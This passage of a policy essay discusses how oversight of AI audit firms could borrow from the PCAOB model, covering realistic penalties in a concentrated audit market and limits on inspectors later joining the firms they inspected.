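Punishment is the hardest part of the PCAOB model to transfer to AI auditing. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large accounting firms from five to four, and regulators have since had reason to hesitate before destroying another. If there were only three AI auditors, banning one could leave a developer unable to get the audit that the law requires, and the auditors would know it. The official who licenses verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty. An inspector would need smaller penalties that it could realistically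 impose, such as barring the individuals responsible, stopping a firm from taking new clients for a year, or making it pay a rival to repeat the audit.

It would also have to hire from developers and the firms it inspects, because few others would know how to do the work, and some of its staff would expect to return to those employers. The government could forbid inspectors to join a firm they had inspected for a year or two after leaving. But a strict ban would make the job less attractive, and it could cover nearly every employer an AI inspector might want if there were only three audit firms and five developers.
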